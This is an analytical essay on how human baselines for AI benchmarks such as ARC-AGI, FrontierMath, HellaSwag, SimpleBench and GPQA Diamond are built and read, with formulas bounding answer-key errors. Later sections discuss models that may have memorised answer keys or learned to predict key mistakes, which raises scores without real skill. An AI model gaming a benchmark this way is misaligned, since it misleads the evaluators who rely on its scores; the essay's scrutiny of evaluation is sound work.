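The 100% is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, not any one person's score on the test. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in person on a large pool of candidate tasks. A task could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two tries, and for tasks with several test grids, solving one grid was enough. The share was therefore bound to be 100%. Each participant attempted about 33 test grids on average, while the set on which ARC Prize scores commercial models has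 120 tasks.

This filter removes tasks that nobody can solve, but it lets through many that only a minority can. For example, if each person has a one in five chance of solving a task and nine people try it, two or more will succeed about 56% of the time.

The same study supports several lower figures. The average success rate per task was 75%, and across all attempts, people solved 66% of test grids. Both figures seem to include the public training tasks, where Chollet and colleagues put the tasks that most people solved easily. For the 120 tasks used to score commercial models, the paper charts how many people solved each one, and by one reading of the chart the average is about 4.8. Nine or ten people tried each task, so the average person solved roughly half of the tasks they tried.

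Even that figure may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned a bonus for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones. The study also counted looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so it recorded a failure when someone looked briefly at a difficult grid and moved on. A person with unlimited time and a reason to finish would probably solve more than half.

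OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%, according to ARC Prize. All three solve nearly twice as many tasks as the average participant did, but they would seem slightly behind people to someone who took the 100% as one person's score. The published results do not include one person's score on the full set, so it is unknown whether any individual could match the models.

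### ARC-AGI-3: the median of those who finished

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who played in supervised sessions in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), instead reports 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The benchmark included a game only if at least two people completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the benchmark is based on this rule.

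For the 25 public games, ARC Prize published how many people played and how many finished.

| Game | People who played | People who completed every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

The last row gives a completion rate of 42%, or 45% if every game counts equally. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed to finish. The public games are easier than the private ones that determine official scores, so the completion rate on the private games is probably lower.

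A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, as well as on which levels it completes, so the score is not a completion rate. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model completes it in *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

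The choice of *h* also depends on a rule for summarising people's results. At first, *h* was the action count of the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck, because on at least one level players could rule out the shortest solution with an early choice, before they could know better. It switched to the median player and raised the cap so that beating the baseline on some levels can make up for a poor result on another. ARC Prize puts the overall effect of these changes at about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be large. If the second-best player took 40 actions and the median player took 60, a model that also took 60 would have scored 44% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

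ARC Prize's "median player" is the median only among people who completed the level, since those who gave up have no action count. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. Two of 12 players finished the last level of sp80, so the baseline there is the slower of those two, and the ten who failed don't affect it. A score of 100% means matching the typical successful player, and a typical participant would score much less because most participants left many games unfinished.

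The best models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at its highest reasoning setting the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The page compares the model with "the median tested human", but on many levels the median person tested did not finish, so the model beat a stronger group than that phrase implies.

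GPT-6.2 has since scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, but at most 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-setup scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2. In either setup, these scores are far above an average participant's.

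### FrontierMath: six baselines from one afternoon

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate exercises to questions that would challenge a Fields medallist. In 2025 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, ran a competition at MIT to see how well people would do. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours to work on 23 problems and could use the internet, but not generative AI.

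The members of each team worked together, so each team's score already combines several people's work before any averaging. Epoch AI then summarised the eight teams' scores in several ways and compared the results with the score of o4-mini-medium, the leading model on FrontierMath at the time.

| Problems counted | Average team | Solved by any team | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 competition problems | 19% | 35% | 22% |
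| The same, reweighted to match the full benchmark | about 30% | 52% | about 37% |
| The 8 needing at most undergraduate background | about 50% | 75% | about 50% |

In every row, the model matches or beats the average team but scores below the teams combined. Its lead in the first row is tiny, since it solved five problems and the average team solved between four and five.

Epoch AI thinks the 19% is too low as a measure of what experts can do. Sixteen of the 23 problems were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four fields. A team without a topologist could lose points for reasons that have little to do with mathematical reasoning. The scoring may also have lowered the figure. Advanced problems earned twice as many points as general ones, and a first correct answer in each field earned a bonus, so a team trying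 to win would not always have tried to solve as many problems as possible.

The 35% is the share of problems that at least one team solved, which makes up for these gaps in expertise. But where several teams had the right specialist, it gives people eight independent tries at a problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI therefore puts human performance on the competition problems between the two scores, at 20% to 30%.

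The competition was also harder than the full benchmark, because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the benchmark. To correct for this, Epoch AI calculated the success rate at each difficulty level and weighted the levels by their share of the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. On this basis, Epoch AI suggests a human baseline of 30% to 50% for FrontierMath as a whole.

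Epoch AI gives a good reason to distrust the reweighted figures. The same calculation predicts that o4-mini-medium would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model scored 19% when Epoch AI ran it. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level. If the calculation overstates people's scores by the same factor, the 30% and 52% shrink to about 15% and 27%. That correction is crude, because people and models may not find the same problems hard, but the 30% to 50% range still depends on an adjustment that failed the only available check.

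Each summary is valid. The 19% measures how well a mixed team of talented mathematicians does in an afternoon, and the 35% measures how much the mathematicians in the room could solve between them. More time would probably have raised both. Participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem alone, while the model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. The model scored 22%, so whether it beat the human baseline depends on which of the two figures is used.

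### Composite experts

Another approach is to use the best human result on each task. *TasteVal*, released in October 2026, does this for its eight machine-learning research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the human baseline. This baseline describes a composite researcher who does as well on every problem as the most successful person who attempted it.

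Such a baseline rises with the number of experts who tried. If experts' results on a problem follow a bell curve, the best of two averages about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three about 0.8, and the best of ten about 1.5. TasteVal had an average of three experts per problem, so its baseline is well above what a typical expert would achieve but probably below what the best researchers in the field could.

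The model's result, by contrast, is an average of six runs on each problem, not the best run. This puts the model at a disadvantage, so Claude Opus 5.5's lead of more than two to one in computing power is stronger evidence than the same lead over an average expert would have been. But there are only eight problems, and the human score on any one of them may depend on how well a single expert happened to do that week.

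MMLU's expert score combines estimates for different subjects, and no experts took the benchmark itself to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who released MMLU in 2020, reported that crowdworkers scored 34.5%, less than ten points above random guessing. They estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. Where a subject's questions came from a real exam, they used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess.

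The 89.8% therefore represents a different top candidate in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and no individual could be expected to score that high. It is also a poor estimate of how well typical professionals do in their own fields, because most score below the 95th percentile on their exams. It roughly indicates how well outstanding candidates would do if each took only their own subject, but the guesses behind it are too imprecise to justify the decimal place.

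### Scales anchored to the world's population

By late 2024, leading models scored around 90% on MMLU, about the same as the estimated score for experts. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons depend too much on which people and items a benchmark happens to use. It proposes replacing the single human score with difficulty scales, on which each level corresponds to the share of the world's population that could solve an item. A model's level could then be compared across benchmarks, including ones that no human has taken.

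The method has four steps:

1. The researchers collect test items for which they know what share of people answered correctly. Theirs come from two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), an open set of cognitive tests called ICAR, a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and a benchmark called ReliabilityBench.
2. A language model rates how much each item demands on 18 scales, such as attention, knowledge and quantitative reasoning, from 0 to 5 or more.
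3. A language model reads the item, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. It then estimates what share of the whole world's population would answer correctly, allowing for such things as age, schooling, language and forgetting.
4. The researchers convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level, *L* = −log_*B*(*p*), where *B* is the factor by which success becomes rarer from one level to the next.

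Suppose 40% of a group of university students solve an item, and the language model estimates that 8% of all people would. If *B* is 10, the item's level is −log₁₀(0.08), or about 1.1. An item that 1% of people can solve is at level 2, and an item that 0.1% can solve is at level 3.

The original scales assumed that *B* was 10 throughout, but Romero and colleagues estimate it at about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. About one person in 4,900 would then be able to solve a level 3 item on the attention scale, compared with one in 130 on the knowledge scale, so items at the same level on different original scales were not equally hard for people. For comprehension, *B* was close to 1, which means that items rated as more demanding were hardly any harder for people.

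The method depends on the third step, but the researchers could check the language models only on a smaller problem because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these items. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, an improvement on the error of about 7 points from using the subgroup's own rate as the prediction.

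On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so by that measure the language models made the estimates worse on the test that most resembles the intended use. Romero and colleagues expect better models and calibration to close the gap. They also report that errors grow with cultural distance, and warn that the models' Western bias could end up in scales meant to represent everyone.

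Both checks were also easier than the real task. Each subgroup was part of the group whose score the model had to predict, and everyone in that group had chosen, or been chosen, to take the test. The world's population includes billions of people unlike anyone in the data, such as adults who never went to school. For very hard items, there is hardly any human data to extrapolate from. A sample of 1,000 people will almost certainly contain nobody who can solve a problem, whether one person in 100,000 can solve it or one in a million. At those levels, the difference between two points on the scale comes from a language model's estimate.

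## What a near-perfect human score implies

A human score of 95% or more is good evidence that a benchmark's questions have answers and that most of its answer key is right, so a model's poor score is hard to blame on the test. The human score is much less useful for judging a model that does better than people. A test can also have serious faults even when people score that high.

### How a high human score limits errors in the key

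Suppose people who have never seen the answer key average 97% on a four-option test. Guessing would give them 25%, so something in the questions must be leading them to the answers in the key. Their score also limits how many of those answers can be wrong.

Let *w* be the share of items where the key is wrong, and *u* the share with two equally good answers, of which the key accepts only one. A perfect solver loses every item of the first kind. On the second kind, the solver has no reason to prefer either answer and gives the accepted one half the time. The ceiling is therefore

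ceiling = 1 − *w* − *u*/2.

If the answer key is wrong on 4% of the items and another 6% have two equally good answers, a perfect solver would score 93% on average. It would lose an average of half a point on each item with two good answers, and two-thirds of a point on an item with three.

People should not do better than a perfect solver. If they average 97%, a perfect solver should average at least 97%, so *w* + *u*/2 can be at most 3%, where *w* is the share of items with a wrong key and *u* is the share with two good answers. The key could be wrong on up to 3% of the items if none had two good answers, or up to 6% could have two good answers if the key were never wrong.

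The limit is looser when people answered only a few items. A score of 97% on 100 items has a 95% interval from about 91.5% to 99%, so *w* + *u*/2 could be as high as 8.5%. With 1,000 items, the maximum drops to about 4.3%. The rule for combining people's answers also matters. If an item counts as solved when any one of five people matches the key, a single careless answer can make a faulty item look sound.

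The limit doesn't hold if people make the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the key also lists 10 cents, the item raises the human score, and a perfect solver loses a point.

If a share *s* of people give the same wrong answer as the key, people lose only 1 − *s* of a point on average for each faulty item, and the limit becomes *w*(1 − *s*) + *u*/2 ≤ 3%. With no ambiguous items, *w* could be as high as 6% if half the people share each mistake, and 15% if 80% of them do. Ambiguous items can also go unnoticed when most people happen to prefer the accepted answer. Taking a majority vote makes them even harder to notice, because it exaggerates that preference.

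Shared mistakes are most likely when the answer key comes from people like those who take the test. The human score on the first version of SQuAD, for example, measured only how much crowdworkers agreed with each other, and they could all have misread the same passage.

Other errors in an answer key are easier to catch. Declerck and colleagues found one in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The answer key marks "yes" as correct. Few careful readers would agree, so an item like this lowers the human score, as the formula assumes.

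### HellaSwag

The formula covers only faults that change which answer is right. A test can have many other faults without lowering people's scores, as HellaSwag does. Its designers took passages from video descriptions and WikiHow articles and had an early GPT model write wrong endings. They kept the endings that a language model rated most plausible, intending people to find them absurd, and had human validators review the result. People were supposed to score about 95%, and the models of the time less than 50%.

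Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 items of the public validation set. On a sample also labelled by two sets of human annotators, the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| The key's answer is not the best one | 1.1% |
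| More than one option is correct | 8.0% |
| The correct ending is illogical | 3.2% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the passage | 30.9% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Utterly implausible wrong endings | 85.1% |

The first two rows give a ceiling of 1 − 0.011 − 0.080/2, or 94.9%, which is almost exactly what people score. The match is partly luck, since the human figure is approximate and some items may have three good endings. The researchers also told Gemini which answer was official, which may have made it too willing to accept it. Still, people seem to do about as well on HellaSwag as its answer key allows, and their score was a good guide to how many answers were wrong or disputed.

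The faults in the other rows did not show up in the near-perfect human score, because an absurd wrong ending makes an item easier for people and a typo rarely stops them from understanding a sentence. For example, one wrong ending is advice to improve the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which people can reject without reading the passage.

Models can also reject such endings without the passage. When Chizhov and colleagues removed it, an average of 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. That figure includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so it doesn't measure accuracy, but accuracy was also high. Qwen 2.5 32B got about 92% right with the passage and 70% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. All ten models answered the same 18% of items correctly without the passage. The effect varied with the model and the method, and OLMo 2 32B kept only half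 of its answers when it had to reply with an option's number.

The faults also distort scores in both directions, in ways that have little to do with common sense. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 62% overall, but 54% on items with language errors in the correct ending and 65% on items with language errors in the wrong endings.

In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to answer from the options alone scored 87% on HellaSwag, about eight points below the human score of 95%. A model that scores 91% is well above chance and close to people, but it may have shown very little of the skill that the test is meant to measure. People presumably read the passage and use common sense, but we can't tell from their score whether the questions require either. Finding that out requires running models without the passage, or asking people to answer without it.

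### When a model scores far below people

Suppose people average 97% on a test and a model scores 62%. If the highest achievable score is at least 97%, a perfect solver would lose at most three points, so at least 35 of the model's 38 lost points are due to its own shortfall. If people had averaged only 65%, the same calculation would show only that at least three of the lost points were due to the model. A high human score therefore makes a low model score much easier to interpret, provided the model answered enough items to rule out bad luck.

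The calculation does not show what the model lacks. Besides doing the task the benchmark is named after, a model has to read the instructions, interpret any pictures, and reply in a format that the scoring program accepts. People may do these other steps so easily that the test's designers never think of them.

The SuperGLUE leaderboard, as reproduced by Declerck and colleagues in 2023, had an extreme case. VEGA v2, one of the five best systems, scored 96.0 on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored −0.4 on a diagnostic set with the same kind of task, which uses a correlation scale on which guessing gets about 0. People scored 76.6 on that set, and the other four systems scored between 67.8 and 72.9. A system that does so well on RTE would probably beat guessing on the diagnostic set, so the most likely explanation is a fault in how its answers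 reached the scoring program.

The cause of a model's failure is even harder to isolate when the task involves pictures. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an informal test with a piece of IKEA furniture. Staff laid out and labelled the parts, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%, while limited testing suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. A model might fail because it can't tell two similar boards apart in a photograph, misreads the drawings in the manual, or loses track of the steps.

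More systematic evidence also points to vision as a source of errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' remaining wrong answers, although that share depends partly on how many of the prompts include pictures. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, as one would expect if the models were misperceiving the pictures.

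An evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the task at a time. If a model counts the mugs correctly from a written description of the picture, it can count but has trouble reading the image. If it succeeds when allowed to answer in its own words, the required format caused the failure. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, reports that some models improved slightly when given a specially written prompt. The standard prompt therefore probably does not explain why they scored so far below people, but the experiment could not show which kind of reasoning they lacked.

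### Little room above people

If people score 97%, a model can beat them by at most three points. A model that is slightly more careful than people and one that could solve far harder problems may both score 99%.

Differences in accuracy are misleading near the top of the scale. A four-point gain from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the errors, while one from 55% to 59% removes less than a tenth. Comparing error rates corrects for this, but it also magnifies the effect of any faults in the test. On a 100-item test, a model that goes from 98% to 99% halves its errors by getting one more item right, and the answer key may be wrong on that item.

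Only errors below the ceiling are avoidable, so a fair comparison has to subtract each score from the ceiling. Small changes in the ceiling greatly change the result. The table gives an example in which people score 95% and a model scores 97%.

| Ceiling | People's avoidable errors | Model's avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 98% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 97% | 2 points | None |

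The model makes 60% as many avoidable errors as people if the answer key is perfect, a third as many if the ceiling is 98%, and none if the ceiling is 97%. Few benchmark designers know their benchmark's ceiling precisely enough to tell which row applies.

A model can score above the ceiling. Declerck and colleagues note that systems can find accidental patterns linking the training items to the test items, and use them to give the official answer without real evidence for it. People can't do this. A model that has learned to predict the answer key's mistakes gains a point by answering "yes" to the question about shower gel, while a model that reads the passage carefully loses one. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore reflect worse judgement.

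When people score close to 100%, their few errors are also a poor measure of their ability. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) introduced KidGym, a set of 12 grid-based tasks, some with three levels of difficulty. At least 30 people took each task at each level. The lowest score at any level was 93%, and participants made only 12 errors in 971 attempts overall. In interviews, they said all the tasks were relatively easy and attributed some of their errors to misclicks. A model with no errors would score 1.2 points higher than people did, and part of that gap would be due to misclicks.

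Giving the test to several people would help separate slips from real difficulty. If each of five people slips on a random 3% of the items, their majority answer would be wrong on only about 0.03%. If the majority answer is still wrong on 3%, most people are missing the same items, and either those items are hard or the answer key is wrong. An evaluator who has each person's answers can check this without a vote, because slips are scattered across the test while hard or faulty items each collect many errors.

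Benchmark designers can make scores near 100% more informative by correcting errors in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised existing benchmarks so that a reliable model should score 100%. Six of them cover mathematics, from single-operation sums to high-school problems. A model's result is the hardest benchmark on which it makes no mistakes. This result is meaningful only if the key has no errors, because one wrong answer in it would fail every model that solved the item correctly.

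Another option is stricter scoring. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, which hardly separates them. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and counted how often a model got every variant in a family right on all four tries. By that rule, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

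If 3% of answers were wrong at random, a model would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. When any success in four tries counted, the top five models passed every family, so they could solve these tasks but did not do so reliably.

If the answer key has no errors and the scoring is strict, a benchmark on which people score almost perfectly can show how close a model is to never failing at easy tasks. Measuring how far a model's abilities extend beyond people's takes harder tasks. Epoch AI suggests unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and optimisation problems. In an optimisation problem such as making a program run faster, a model's score can keep rising long after it passes the best human result.

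### Questions kept because people solved them

Many benchmark designers try their questions on people and keep only those that people answer correctly. The people who tried the questions are then bound to score close to 100% on the finished test, as with the 100% usually given for ARC-AGI-2. New test-takers will often score lower, because some questions were kept only because earlier test-takers got them right by luck.

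Suppose half of the candidate questions are easy ones that 90% of people can answer, and half are harder ones that only 50% can answer. The designers show each question to three people and keep it if all three get it right. An easy question is kept 73% of the time (0.9³) and a harder one 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so about 85% of the questions kept are easy.

| People and questions | Average score |
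|---|---|
| Anyone, on all the candidate questions | 70% |
| The three people who did the filtering, on the questions kept | 100% |
| New people, on the questions kept | 84% |

The filter has made the test easier, so new people do better than the original 70%. But the 100% results from the filtering, and the correct human baseline is 84%. To measure that baseline, the designers would have to test people who did not help choose the questions.

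Designers who want to expose a weakness in AI often apply a second filter, keeping only questions that models get wrong. An original prompt could enter Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that people could solve it easily without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. These filters suit an exam meant to find surprising failures, but they also guarantee a gap between people and the models used for filtering. The size of that gap therefore can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

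Together, the two filters also favour questions on which people share the key-writer's mistake. Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains five questions where the key is wrong and 80% of people make the same mistake. A good model answers all five correctly, so it is scored wrong on all five. It also misses 10% of the 995 sound questions. The designers keep a question only if the model's answer disagrees with the key and all three human answers agree with it. If people answer sound questions correctly 97% of the time, about 91 sound questions and two or three faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions has risen from 0.5% to 2.7%.

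### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is designed to be easy for people and hard for models. It asks about space and time and about social situations, and it includes trick questions whose wording invites a wrong answer. It has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, so random guessing would average 16.7%. A model's score is its average over five runs.

When the test was new, people scored 83.7% and the best of 13 models, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o mini later scored 10.7%, which is below chance, probably because it chose the tempting wrong answers to the trick questions.

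| Date | Leading model | Score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | o1-preview | 41.7% | 42.0 points below |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | 7.3 points below |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | 1.8 points below |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 2.9 points above |

The June result comes from Mikhail Doroshenko's benchmark newsletter, and the September result comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard by the software company Tabbit. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, just behind Claude Fable 5.1. Copes (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* that Gemini 4 Neon was in second place in November 2026. If the September entries still stood, Gemini 4 Neon must have scored at least 86.5%.

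The leaders' position relative to people is less certain than it looks in the table, because the human score comes from only nine people. According to Tabbit, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. With 225 answers, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the 95% interval is roughly 79% to 89%. Differences between the nine people would widen the interval. The scores of 81.9% and 86.6% are both inside the 79% to 89% range, so we can't tell from these data whether models passed people in the summer of 2026, some months earlier, or not yet.

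People also got about one question in six wrong, which is a lot for a test of everyday reasoning. Some of those errors probably came from people falling for the tricks, and others may come from disputable answers in the key. From the human score, we can conclude only that *w* + *u*/2 is at most about 16%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 84% to 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 may therefore have anywhere from almost no points to 13 points left to gain.

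The SimpleBench team was right that the models of the time often failed at questions most people could answer. But the team had looked for such questions, and the gap between human and model scores did not reflect a lasting limit on what language models can do. By May 2026, Epoch AI had observed that these "gotchas" were getting harder to find, although some models still advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI expects gotchas to have limited practical importance because a model working on a longer task is more likely to notice its own mistake.

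A larger human study would cost little compared with building a new benchmark. If 50 people answered 25 questions each, the margin of error from the choice of questions would fall from about five points to two. Each question would also get about six answers, enough to identify questions where several people agree on an answer that differs from the key. Checking these questions by hand would give the first usable estimate of SimpleBench's ceiling.

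## When experts fall well short: telling a hard test from a faulty one

When experts average 65% on a test, their score hardly limits how many errors the answer key could contain. A perfect solver could score 100% if the items the experts missed are just hard, but would score only 65% if the key is wrong on those items. So *w* + *u*/2 in the ceiling formula could be anything from 0 to 35%.

A model's score of 80% means different things on a hard test and a faulty one. If the items are hard but the answer key is right, the model has beaten the experts and has 20 points left to gain. If the key is wrong on 35% of items, at least 15 of the model's 80 points come from matching wrong answers.

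### What GPQA's experts got wrong

GPQA is a benchmark of four-option science questions. Two experts in the question writer's field and three skilled non-experts tried to answer each question. In a post on an NYU website, one of the benchmark's creators reports that the experts chose the official answer 65% of the time on the full set, so up to 35% of the questions could contain mistakes.

The team then read the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements with the question writer, the expert described making a mistake. Those cases account for about 9 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, so counting them as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74% and lowers the possible share of faulty questions to 26%.

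The true share may well be lower. An expert who guessed because they didn't know the answer has no specific mistake to describe, and experts in the same subfield often know different things. They may also have worked quickly, since the post's rough budget allows 15 minutes for each expert's attempt. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question with web access and scored only 34%. The experts scored about 31 points higher, which would be very odd if much of the answer key were wrong, because knowing more chemistry shouldn't make people more likely to choose the key's wrong answers.

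Experts' comments are not fully reliable, though. One physics question misused a technical term and had an error in a formula. The first expert to check it still accepted the official answer, said they had made "a careless mistake", and praised the question. The second expert pointed out the incorrect wording, but it stayed because the team revised questions only once, after the first expert's review.

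That question also shows that a question with a mistake can still be answerable. The first expert noted that a solver could find the official answer by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions. A physicist later told the team that the official answer was recognisably the right one despite the error in the formula. So the share of questions with mistakes can be larger than the share a perfect solver would get wrong.

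### Scores above the experts' agreement rate

The post's author suggests treating the experts' agreement rate as an estimate of the ceiling. On the full set, a model that improves from 50% to 70% is probably getting better at science. Above 74%, further gains would come increasingly from questions on which the experts and the writer disagree, many of which may be faulty. A model can gain points on faulty questions by predicting the mistakes that question writers tend to make. This reasoning assumes models learn to answer the sound questions first.

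The argument applies much less to GPQA Diamond, the subset that most evaluators use. Diamond includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other missed through a clear mistake. The author estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. The uncertainty comes from experts who chose the official answer for a bad reason.

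Keeping only the questions that both experts answer correctly removes fewer faulty ones when experts often share the writer's mistake. Suppose 20% of the full set has a wrong answer key, and experts match the wrong answer on a quarter of those questions, as they would by guessing. To average 65% overall, they must get 75% of the sound questions right, and about 3% of the questions left after filtering are faulty. If experts instead share the writer's mistake half the time and still average 65%, about 12% of the remaining questions are faulty. Perhaps the only way to find out how often experts shared the mistake is for writers and experts to talk through each question together.

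### What a score of 96% suggests about Diamond

By late November 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page was 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. The same model at a different reasoning setting scored 96.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. Vals AI, another testing company, lists a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It no longer tests new models on Diamond because it considers the benchmark saturated.

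A score of 96.3% means missing about seven of the 198 questions. If the model worked out its answers without having seen the answer key, the key can be wrong on only about seven questions, or a few more if some are ambiguous and the model happened to guess the keyed answer. At the pessimistic end of the author's range, 26% of the key, or about 51 answers, would be wrong, and the model would have matched at least 44 of them. Nobody could predict that many specific mistakes from a general sense of how question writers go wrong, so either the key is mostly right or the model has seen it.

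An estimate from Epoch AI fits the first explanation. According to LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, Epoch AI thinks about 8% of Diamond's questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If all 16 had the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect solver would score 92%. If all 16 had two equally good answers, it would average 96%, almost exactly what the best models score.

Models could still have memorised GPQA's answers, which have been online with the questions since 2023. A model that had memorised the answer key would score close to 100% however many errors the key contained, so its score couldn't be used to judge the key's quality. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspicious case on another benchmark, Omni-MATH. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement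 at a 2023 mathematics tournament. Nobody could work this out without the tournament's papers, but GPT-5 gave the right answer.

Questions with wrong official answers help to detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised those answers will agree with them, while one that solves the questions should not. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that on benchmarks for reward models, which rate other models' answers, one model agreed with apparently wrong official answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether the model had seen the benchmarks in training or its developers had tuned it too closely to them.

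Diamond has too few confirmed errors to run this test properly. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports two Diamond questions on which all seven model runs chose the same answer, which differed from the official one. A manual check of one question found independent support for the models' answer. The models evidently had not memorised the official answer to that question, or did not rely on it. One question is weak evidence about the other 197, but it counts against wholesale memorisation.

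### Which expert score belongs to Diamond

At least four expert scores for GPQA are in circulation, and they come from different people or different questions.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's own expert checkers | Full set | Counts every disagreement as an error |
| 74% | The same people | Full set | Counts admitted mistakes as agreement |
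| Just under 70% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI in 2024 | Diamond | Comes from people who did not help filter the questions |
| 81.3% | GPQA's own expert checkers | Diamond | Comes from the answers used to filter the questions |

Artificial Analysis gives 65% as the score of PhD experts on Diamond, but that figure is for the full set. LabIndex lists 81.3%, which is for Diamond but is too high because, as with some other human scores, the experts' own answers helped decide which questions to keep. At least one of the two experts had to be right on every Diamond question. If 81.3% is the average over both experts' answers, then on about 37% of the questions one expert was right and the other was wrong.

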